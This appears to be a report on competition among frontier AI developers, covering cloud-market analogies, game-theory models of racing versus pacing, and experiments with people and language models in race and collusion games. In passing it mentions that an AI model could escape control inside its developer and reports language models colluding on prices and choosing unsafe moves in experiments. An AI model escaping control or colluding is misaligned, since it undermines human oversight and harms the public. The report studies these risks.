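Many firms on Azure use a single model even though switching is easy. They may be satisfied with it, or the gain from a better one may be too small to justify the testing. Their supplier is still less secure than a cloud company with the same customers, because they could leave quickly if a rival model became sufficiently better or cheaper.

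### What could make models harder to replace

Agents are likely to make switching harder because they need access to a company's systems. An agent that pays invoices, for example, must be able to use the company's email, accounts and bank, with limits on what it may do in each. If the company replaces the agent, it has to set up this access again and check that the new agent respects the limits. The CMA has encountered a similar problem in cloud computing. In November 2026 it began collecting evidence on how developers manage access across clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

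Memory could make switching even harder. After a year of work, an assistant may have built up notes on a customer's projects, preferences and past mistakes. A rival model of equal quality would start without them. Customers could take the notes with them if the notes were plain text and the developer allowed it, but a developer that wanted to keep its customers could make the notes difficult to export, much as cloud providers used egress fees to discourage customers from moving their data.

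Large companies also have to approve a new supplier. Amodei told Patel that they adopt even an easy tool such as Claude Code months later than start-ups do, because it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. He was explaining why AI spreads gradually, but the same checks also delay a switch to a competitor's model. If a better model would save a company $100,000 a month and stay ahead for four months, a start-up that switches at once saves $400,000. A bank that takes three months to approve the model saves $100,000, minus the cost of the approval, and may reasonably decide not to switch.

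The last of these forces is software with a built-in AI model. The CMA plans to examine whether Microsoft's customers can freely choose AI tools other than its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft says Copilot and its other products are open and work with other companies' products.

Other developments could keep switching easy. AWS and Microsoft are adopting common standards for connecting agents to their clouds, and connections built to such a standard may work with any developer's agent. A capable agent could also do much of the work of replacing another. Simple uses of AI, such as translating a document, will most likely remain easy to move, while agents that run part of a business become much harder to replace. Developers would then have a strong reason to compete for those business customers now, even at a loss.

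### What carries over to AI

Cloud computing is fairly good evidence for the forecast that a few firms will dominate frontier AI. The cloud market grew to two and a half times its size between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, yet the top three firms held 61 per cent of it at both dates. If AI followed the same pattern, three large developers would hold most of the market alongside many smaller competitors, some of them profitable in specialised work.

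Cloud computing provides weaker evidence that the same firms will stay in the lead. Google replaced IBM as the third-largest cloud company even though customers hardly ever switched providers. AI customers can currently switch much more easily, so developers' rankings should change more often, and a developer without other income might not survive a long period behind the leaders.

The analogy is weakest on profits, because an AI model earns money for a much shorter time than a data centre. If AWS stopped building tomorrow, most of its customers would keep paying for years, since their systems already run there. If an AI developer stopped training, rivals could overtake its model within months. AI developers therefore have to spend heavily just to keep their customers, while cloud companies do so to grow. Agents and memory could narrow this difference, but only if customers become attached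 to the developer and not just to the cloud that sells them its model.

That last condition matters because the cloud companies already hold their customers' data. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, claims that customers want AI to run close to their data and applications, most of which he says are on AWS. Garman has an interest in saying so, and in 2025 the CMA found that AI had only a limited effect on customers' choice of cloud, although it expected that effect to grow. If Garman is right, a business that buys Claude through Amazon could switch to an OpenAI model and remain an Amazon customer. AI could then produce profits as durable as cloud computing's, but the cloud companies would collect most of them.

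## Game-theory models of racing with few developers

Cournot's and Bertrand's models treat competition as if it happened only once. Firms that compete for years can punish one another, so a few of them may hold back without agreeing to, which economists call tacit coordination. AI developers race when they develop capabilities as fast as possible, and pace when they hold them back so that safety work can keep up. If developers could coordinate this way on research, a small group might race less than a large one.

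### Holding back on prices

Suppose that n identical firms charge the price a monopolist would and share a profit of M in each period. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole of M for one period. The others then start a price war, and nobody earns anything afterwards. A dollar in the next period is worth d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, is lower if firms are impatient or the market may not last. A firm that never cheats earns M/n in every period, which is worth (M/n)/(1 − d) in total. It has no reason to cheat if

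(M/n)/(1 − d) ≥ M, which means that d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain restraint, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. An extra firm makes restraint harder because it reduces each firm's share of the profit, while a firm that cheats can still take the whole market.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If the other firms take k periods to respond, a firm that cheats earns M in each one, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, two firms can sustain restraint if cheating would go undetected for up to six quarters, three firms for up to three quarters, and five firms for up to two.

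Even very patient firms may fail to coordinate. A permanent price war is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains by raising its price alone. We can use the formula to work out when restraint can last, but not how firms would arrive at it without talking to each other.

### Why research is harder to restrain

A firm can match a rival's price cut the next day, but matching a better model takes longer. Suppose two developers each earn $50 billion a year while they hold back, then one secretly speeds up and gains a lead worth $60 billion a year, even after the other starts racing. No discount factor makes restraint worthwhile here, because the cheat is better off in every future year. If the leader can win the market for good, its rival can't punish it later.

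Prices are also easier to see than research. Developers publish what they charge per token, but not everything they are training.

Restraint on prices can make firms compete harder in other ways. Until 1978, regulators controlled American air fares, so airlines competed with more frequent flights and better meals. If AI developers kept their prices high, each customer would bring in more profit, and developers would have reason to spend more on research to win customers. An oligopoly with high margins could therefore race faster than one with thin margins.

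An AI race could end in a catastrophe that destroys every firm's profits. That risk might restrain developers where the fear of a price war does not, and economists have built several models of whether firms would slow down to avoid one.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each firm has a level of capability, safety precautions slow it down, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same set-up.

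In the simplest version, a firm's speed is its capability minus its safety, with safety measured from 0 to 1. If each firm considers losing as bad as a disaster, and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's, the leader will set its safety at only 0.3, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. In a very close race, it approaches 100 per cent.

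Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked how the number of firms affects the choice between speed and safety. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

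When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. A company that owned three laboratories would gain nothing if one overtook another. If the laboratories were separate companies, each would gain by overtaking the others, so each would move some staff and computing from safety to speed.

Above a critical number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth $60 billion if nothing goes wrong, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, and that whoever builds AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100, or minus $4 billion, so a firm with no rivals would not try to build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $40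 billion, while a firm that joins the race with an even chance of winning expects to lose only $22 billion.

The expected loss of $40 billion is the same whether the firm joins or stays out, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, reaches a similar result about when each side deploys its AI. The risk appears in both sides' payoffs and cancels out, so a larger catastrophe deters neither. This reasoning applies only if one side's restraint would leave the danger unchanged.

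Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting computing power in a market of three developers could therefore increase the risk.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, describes two other implications of the model. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down as well. The model also suggests why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while they race. A rule that binds everyone spares each company from sacrificing safety to keep up, so such calls can be both sincere and self-interested.

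### When pacing pays more than racing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh looked for conditions under which two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, each firm sets its speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development.

A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research progresses. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, which may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Because the danger depends only on the leader, the leader can reduce it by slowing down, without its rival's help, at least until the rival catches up.

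Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If they advance together, both firms' profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β per unit of progress. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at a rate x and loses value at a discount rate r is worth 1/(r − x). Firms that pace along the safety threshold advance at speed g and face no danger, so pacing is worth

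P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Firms that race advance at speed 1. A constant hazard h reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value, which they call the effective hazard. Pacing pays at least as much as racing when P ≥ R, which simplifies to

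h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If profits would grow by 20 per cent a year with racing and 10 per cent with pacing, pacing is more profitable only if the hazard from racing is at least 10 per cent a year, or nearly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year. The public might want firms to slow down even if the risk were much lower. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted harm to others.

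A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own growth falls by (1 − g)α, and it gets no compensation from slower progress at its rival. This produces three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

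The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's example values of α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, with a hazard that stays constant above the threshold. The last column uses their formula for hidden models. One unit of time is how long two racing firms' profits take to grow 2.7-fold.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria if firms see everything | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
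|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing | Any |

Firms might still cheat even when both would be better off pacing. In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's progress at once and can respond before a cheater gains a lead. Pacing is then an equilibrium whenever each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing. If the punishment for cheating is to race forever, the threat must also be believable. The hazard must therefore never exceed (1 − g)α, because above that level a firm would not want to carry out the threat.

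In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can end a race alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a firm that has a small lead. If the firm paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down, because the lost lead outweighs the temporary safety.

If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, a leader may prefer to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. Pacing is more likely when firms are more patient, safety research is faster or the danger is greater. When the hazard is low, firms that discount the future heavily enough always race, whatever threats or promises they make.

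### How hidden models weaken restraint

Developers can train and use an AI model for months before outsiders know what it can do. In a second version of their game-theory model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible only when the firm releases it, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. After that, both firms race at the same top speed, so the lead never closes.

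The delay has the same effect as the k periods in the price example. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing can be sustained if secrecy lasts no more than 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is less than a sixth as long. With any delay, racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard, including levels at which it would not be if firms could see everything immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside each company. This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The results differ because teams in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that knows its rival is close also knows that it must cut precautions to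 win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change course later, so they can use what they learn about a rival to punish it for cheating.

The game-theory model probably understates the problem of secrecy, because its hidden capabilities earn nothing and pose no danger until release. Real developers use unreleased AI models to speed up their own research, and an AI model can escape control inside the company that built it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both withholding models in late 2026, so secrecy was already a practical problem for any attempt at mutual restraint.

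### A common rule and the number of labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. The model, from November 2026, covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing to spend on research into stronger models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

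| | Computing spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table is the single research share that would maximise the labs' joint value. Under it, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25 per cent. With N racing labs, each requires a reduction of at least

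Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent.

The requirement is higher for two reasons. Each of the three labs controls only a third of the industry's hazard but gets the whole benefit of finishing its own work sooner. Each can also take the prize from the others, which it couldn't do under a common rule because all three would finish together. Adding a fourth lab strengthens both effects.

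A smaller oligopoly would be somewhat safer in this model, but going from three labs to two helps much less than a common rule. A single lab would choose the same pace as the common rule because it has no rivals. Gan also considered the case where each additional lab brings its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

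One lab's restraint has a limited effect. If one of the three slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing used for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. Gan is also less confident than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow a cautious firm. After a small slowdown by one of three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning, and they speed up if it is worth less.

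In Gan's model, more safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but labs offset part of this benefit by racing faster. If every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, while research into stronger models rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 covers safety audits but not speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

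If the labs published every discovery fully and immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the race would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to weigh all the danger it added.

Gan notes that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. A commercial developer would also have to give up the technical lead that Dwarkesh Patel argues protects its margins. Open-weight models fall well short of this ideal, because their developers let anyone run them but need not explain how they made them.

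The figures of 18 and 69 months are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore cannot be used to predict whether three labs would take 18 months, only to estimate how much a different arrangement would change the pace if they did.

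If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest can produce the assumed race. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making steady progress. If it made none, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not impose a delay.

The 69-month figure depends on another doubtful assumption, that each lab's computing power doubles every six months throughout. At that rate it would grow about 2,900-fold over the 69 months, so 0.06 per cent of the final amount would exceed the lab's entire starting amount. If computing power grew more slowly, as seems likely, the labs would take longer with the same research share, and they would probably choose a different share.

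A more modest comparison is with a shared rule that delays the finish by at most a year. Under that rule, the period in Gan's model would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

### Releasing a product before testing it

Developers also choose when to release what they have built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. Releasing early brings a larger market share, but the firm may have to pay for any damage if the product is unsafe.

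Suppose two firms are developing a product that would earn $100 million in each of two periods if safe, but cause $400 million of damages if unsafe. If both firms release, they split the profits or damages. There is a one-in-four chance that the product is unsafe, both firms' versions have the same flaws, and a test reveals any flaws. If both firms wait for the test, each expects to earn $37.5 million. A firm that releases early on its own expects to lose $25 million in the first period, but if it keeps 90 per cent of the market in the second, it expects to earn $42.5 million in total and leaves its rival with $7.5 million. Both firms therefore release early, and each expects only $25 million.

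If the early firm could keep only 60 per cent of the market, it would expect $20 million from releasing alone, and both firms would wait. So whether a few developers release too soon depends a good deal on how long an early lead lasts. AI customers can currently switch quite easily, which reduces the reward for being early, but agents and memory could increase that reward by making switching harder.

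Competition can also make firms release too late. If tests are poor and the two products are likely to share the same flaws, each firm may wait for the other to release first so it can learn whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to release too early when the risk is fairly low and wait too long when it is higher. When the risk is very high, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

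A monopoly has no rival to beat, but it may still release a product at the wrong time for society, because it may not pay for all the harm the product causes or receive all the benefit it creates. If a safe product is worth twice as much to consumers as it earns for the firm, the firm chooses the best time for society only if it is liable for a third of the harm. With less liability, it releases too readily.

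Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent any further damage. This makes their model more useful for analyzing faulty medical advice than for analyzing an AI system that escapes human control.

### When competition raises spending on safety

If customers prefer a safer product, competition can favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that buy access to one developer's AI model and use it to serve their own customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Each agency can pay for extra safety training to reduce such accidents and their cost.

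Competing firms spend more on this training than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from the others. In Tsoy's equations, each of three firms with moderately similar products values a cut in its accident costs about 1.7 times as highly as the three would if they acted together. But adding firms reduces what each spends, because each has less profit to protect.

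The developer that supplies the model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Frontier developers are in this position when they sell models to other businesses. Tsoy models only one developer, so the result does not show whether rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI makes either safer.

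Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, which largely explains why the result is more favourable to competition than Gan's. An agency keeps the savings from preventing bad legal advice, but a developer that prevents a catastrophe protects its rivals as much as itself. Competition could therefore lead the same company to make its chatbot more reliable while spending too little on preventing a loss of control.

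### Assumptions behind the disagreements

| Model | What firms choose | Can they respond to rivals? | Effect of more firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | No | More danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Yes | Not studied, always two firms |
| Gan | Research share, once | No | Faster race, more danger |
| Choi and colleagues | Release now or test first | Partly | Two competing firms may release too early or too late |
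| Tsoy | Spending on ordinary safety | Only in how much they produce | Each firm spends less |

Gan's model differs most from Fudenberg and Koh's in whether firms can respond to one another. Gan's labs choose once and cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge, so the model's assumptions guarantee that voluntary pacing fails. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously, which gives voluntary pacing its best chance. Real developers fall between these cases because they can examine each other's released models but not those still in training.

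Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms agree about the danger. In the table of hazards, a developer that believed the hazard was 0.9 would want to pace, but one that believed it was 0.3 would prefer to race. The less worried developer could end the restraint, even if its estimate was wrong.

All these models hold the number of firms fixed during the race, but pacing could change that number. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower catches up. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google waited in this way, Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers might also reach the frontier. The added competitors could then make pacing fail, as in the price example, where three firms with a discount factor of 0.7 can restrain themselves but four cannot. Racing might instead leave fewer firms to coordinate later, if its cost drove out the weaker developers.

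A foreign rival creates a similar problem, and a domestic rule may not apply to it. Gan leaves out foreign labs. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model has only two players, so it cannot represent American firms restraining each other while a Chinese firm races.

If American developers slow to half speed while a Chinese developer six months behind continues at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the Chinese developer catches up after a year. From then on, the Chinese developer determines how far capabilities are ahead of safety, and American restraint no longer reduces the danger. Catching up would take longer if Chinese developers lacked chips, or if they relied on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

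## Laboratory experiments on coordination and racing

Game theory gives conditions under which rivals could hold back, but it doesn't show whether real people would manage it. Economists test this by paying volunteers, often students, to run imaginary firms. Most of these experiments are about prices or output, where restraint hurts customers. Restraint among AI developers might protect the public instead, but they would have much the same difficulty trusting a rival.

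### Restraint without talking

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, reviewed earlier experiments based on Cournot's model and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Participants repeatedly chose how much to produce. Firms that cooperated perfectly would together produce half the output at which the price falls to unit cost. The table compares the paper's results with Cournot's prediction for firms that do not cooperate.

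| Number of firms | Cournot prediction, as a share of the output at which price equals unit cost | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | Held back somewhat |
| 3 | 75% | Produced about what Cournot predicts |
| 4 | 80% | Produced the predicted amount or more |
| 5 | 83% | Produced the predicted amount or more |

No market with four or five firms showed restraint, and some came close to the point where profits disappear.

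Three-firm markets are the awkward case, and they matter most for a forecast of three or four AI developers. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people. They found that tacit coordination weakens from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether or not the firms are identical. More time does not seem to help larger groups coordinate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and found that pairs slowly learned to compete less, but no group of four did so permanently.

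However, the number of firms may not be the real cause, because adding firms to an ordinary Cournot game also changes what each gains by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the two effects with 360 participants. Under the ordinary rules, a firm in a pair earned 386 points in Cournot's equilibrium, 418 if both firms held back output and 454 if it cheated while its rival held back. With four firms, the figures were 386, 530 and 755. Moving from two firms to four therefore raised the gain from mutual restraint, but it raised the gain from cheating by more.

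Pairs produced 1.02 times the Cournot prediction, and groups of four produced 1.30 times. Hanaki and Masiliūnas then made profit depend on the rivals' average output instead of their total, which kept the rewards for restraint and cheating the same for every group size. Groups of two, three and four then produced 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the prediction, and the differences were negligible.

For AI, the ordinary result is probably the better guide to what happens when another developer enters, because entry changes the rewards. But three developers with much to gain by cheating could do worse than five with little to gain. Even the pairs in this experiment failed to hold back under the ordinary rules, so a duopoly would not guarantee restraint.

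Language models that set prices show a similar pattern. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two models kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, and four kept them 11 per cent above it. Three models could still coordinate, sometimes at even higher prices, but took longer. Giving two models different information reduced the gap from 22 per cent to 7 per cent. Each AI developer knows things about its own unreleased models that its rivals don't, so this result suggests that restraint among developers may be harder to sustain.

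### What a minute of conversation does

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested how much talking helps firms collude. They had 168 students run firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100, production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price took the whole market. The firms could not communicate in the first phase, but in the second they could exchange typed messages within their group for one minute before each round.

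| Number of firms | Average selling price without talk | With talk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Talking helped groups of four most. Pairs already showed some restraint without talking, while larger groups found it harder to keep their promises. Eight firms that talked did slightly better than two that did not, so communication made more difference here than cutting the number of firms from eight to two.

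These results also show the limits of the theoretical condition for restraint. From the twentieth round on, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each round. Under the condition, that is enough for up to six firms to sustain high prices, yet in groups of four the price fell to 6. With eight firms the condition is not met, but the groups that talked averaged a price of 55. Their promises were not binding, so talking must have helped people settle on a plan and believe that others would follow it.

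Talking kept prices higher even after the chat was removed. Groups of four that talked in the first phase and then lost the chat had an average price of 67 in the silent phase, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. There were six markets of each kind, and prices drifted down during the silent phase. Broken agreements were hard to repair even with the chat available. Once the price in a group of four had dropped below 99, it returned to 100 in the next round only 9 per cent of the time.

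Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison in which firms chose quantities. Pairs again found it easier to coordinate without communicating. They argue that firms which can already do this have less reason to form a cartel, so the pressure to communicate may be greatest among firms that can't.

A market of three to five AI developers is about the size at which talking should help most. But the students had a private, two-way conversation before every decision. Public statements about slowing down, such as those AI companies made in 2026, are a weaker way to coordinate. Fonseca and Normann cite earlier experiments in which one-sided price announcements lost their effect over time, while discussion among all the firms could keep prices high.

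### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had each participant play one of two companies competing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company that was ahead won 100 points, or each got 50 in a tie. Players also earned a little in each round:

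| Your move | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only a winner risked a setback, which would wipe out its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Players do much better when both stay safe than when both race, but each is strongly tempted to abandon mutual safety. In a race with a 90 per cent cap that lasts nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8 each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the prize with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and expects about 99 points.

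Participants chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions when the cap was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60, but they were not. Participants' general taste for gambling did not predict how they raced either.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour best. In the fullest statistical model, players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had chosen Unsafe. This difference would raise a 50 per cent chance of switching to about 65 per cent. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. Being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent.

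The paper's title puts the weaker of these two findings first. The estimated effect of falling behind when both players chose Safe in the previous round is barely statistically significant. After other combinations of moves, the estimated effect was close to zero or in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating it as causal.

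Under the game's rules, a player who is behind has good reason to gamble. A player who is going to lose anyway cannot suffer a setback, so an Unsafe move has no downside unless it leads to at least a tie. A real developer whose investors will leave if it stays behind may have a similar incentive, but a real accident could hurt people outside the company, whichever developer caused it.

Suppose three AI developers are level and holding back while two others trail. The two that trail would have the most reason to cut corners. If either did, the leaders might follow, since people in the experiments reacted more strongly to a rival's unsafe move than to their own position. If each trailing developer had an independent 30 per cent chance of cutting corners in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 51 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if only one trailed.

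In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, a careless rival adds no danger until it catches up, so the leaders would not have to react before then. The experiment suggests that people may react sooner.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into this race in August 2026. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors, so the rules match closely. In two-player races, the models' choices over the first five rounds ranged from very cautious to very reckless:

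| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A model could come close to the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while the two Claude models' races fell almost entirely into two that began with both players choosing safety. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to their rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the size of the risk.

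Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models. Neither model's rate of Unsafe choices rose steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2 per cent of the time with three companies, 26.8 per cent with four and 21.9 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent.

This result is poor evidence that the number of companies doesn't matter, because the larger races also had different payoffs. If every company chose Safe, each gained a third of a point per round in three-company races, gained nothing in four-company races, and lost a fifth of a point in five-company races. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and no matching races with two companies.

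Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position. GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed when Pham and colleagues told it that its company's executive liked risk, probably because the companies in front had already made many Unsafe moves. Such instructions had a far larger effect than rank. Across the models tested, moving from the most cautious description of the executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

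It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how companies run by people would behave.

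### From participants to companies

None of these experiments put three to five people in an AI race, so the case for expecting trouble in groups of that size combines results from the price and output games with results from a two-player race. Combining them is reasonable, but AI developers differ from the participants in ways that could change the outcome.

In the race, each player's screen showed the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. AI developers can't see this information about one another's unreleased models. If people react mainly to what a rival has just done, developers may react to rumours about their rivals' moves, and a false rumour could start a race as easily as a true one.

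Money was a weak motive because racers received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more, and an Unsafe move added less than 3 pence to a round's pay. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would think harder, but it would also have far more to gain by cheating. The setback destroyed only the winner's earnings, so the experiment did not test whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains anyone.

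Participants also started as equals and answered to nobody, whereas Google can survive a slow year more easily than OpenAI, and investors may punish a chief executive who waits. A regulator could make waiting easier by setting a common limit or checking each company's activity. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found that relabelling the choices changed output more than changing the number of firms did, largely because people were drawn to the number 10. A clear, widely known limit might therefore help developers coordinate even before anyone enforces it.

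In the experiments with chat, every firm in the market could join the conversation. If three American developers learned to hold back together while two Chinese developers stayed out, only three of the five firms that had to coordinate would be talking to each other.

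## How AI companies treated restraint and rivalry in 2026

In the experiments with chat, firms held back most when they could all talk privately before each decision. In 2026, American AI companies discussed restraint mostly in public, through essays and social media posts. They were subject to a law that can treat a private agreement between competitors as a crime. Their conduct from September to December is the best evidence so far on whether a few real developers can restrain one another.

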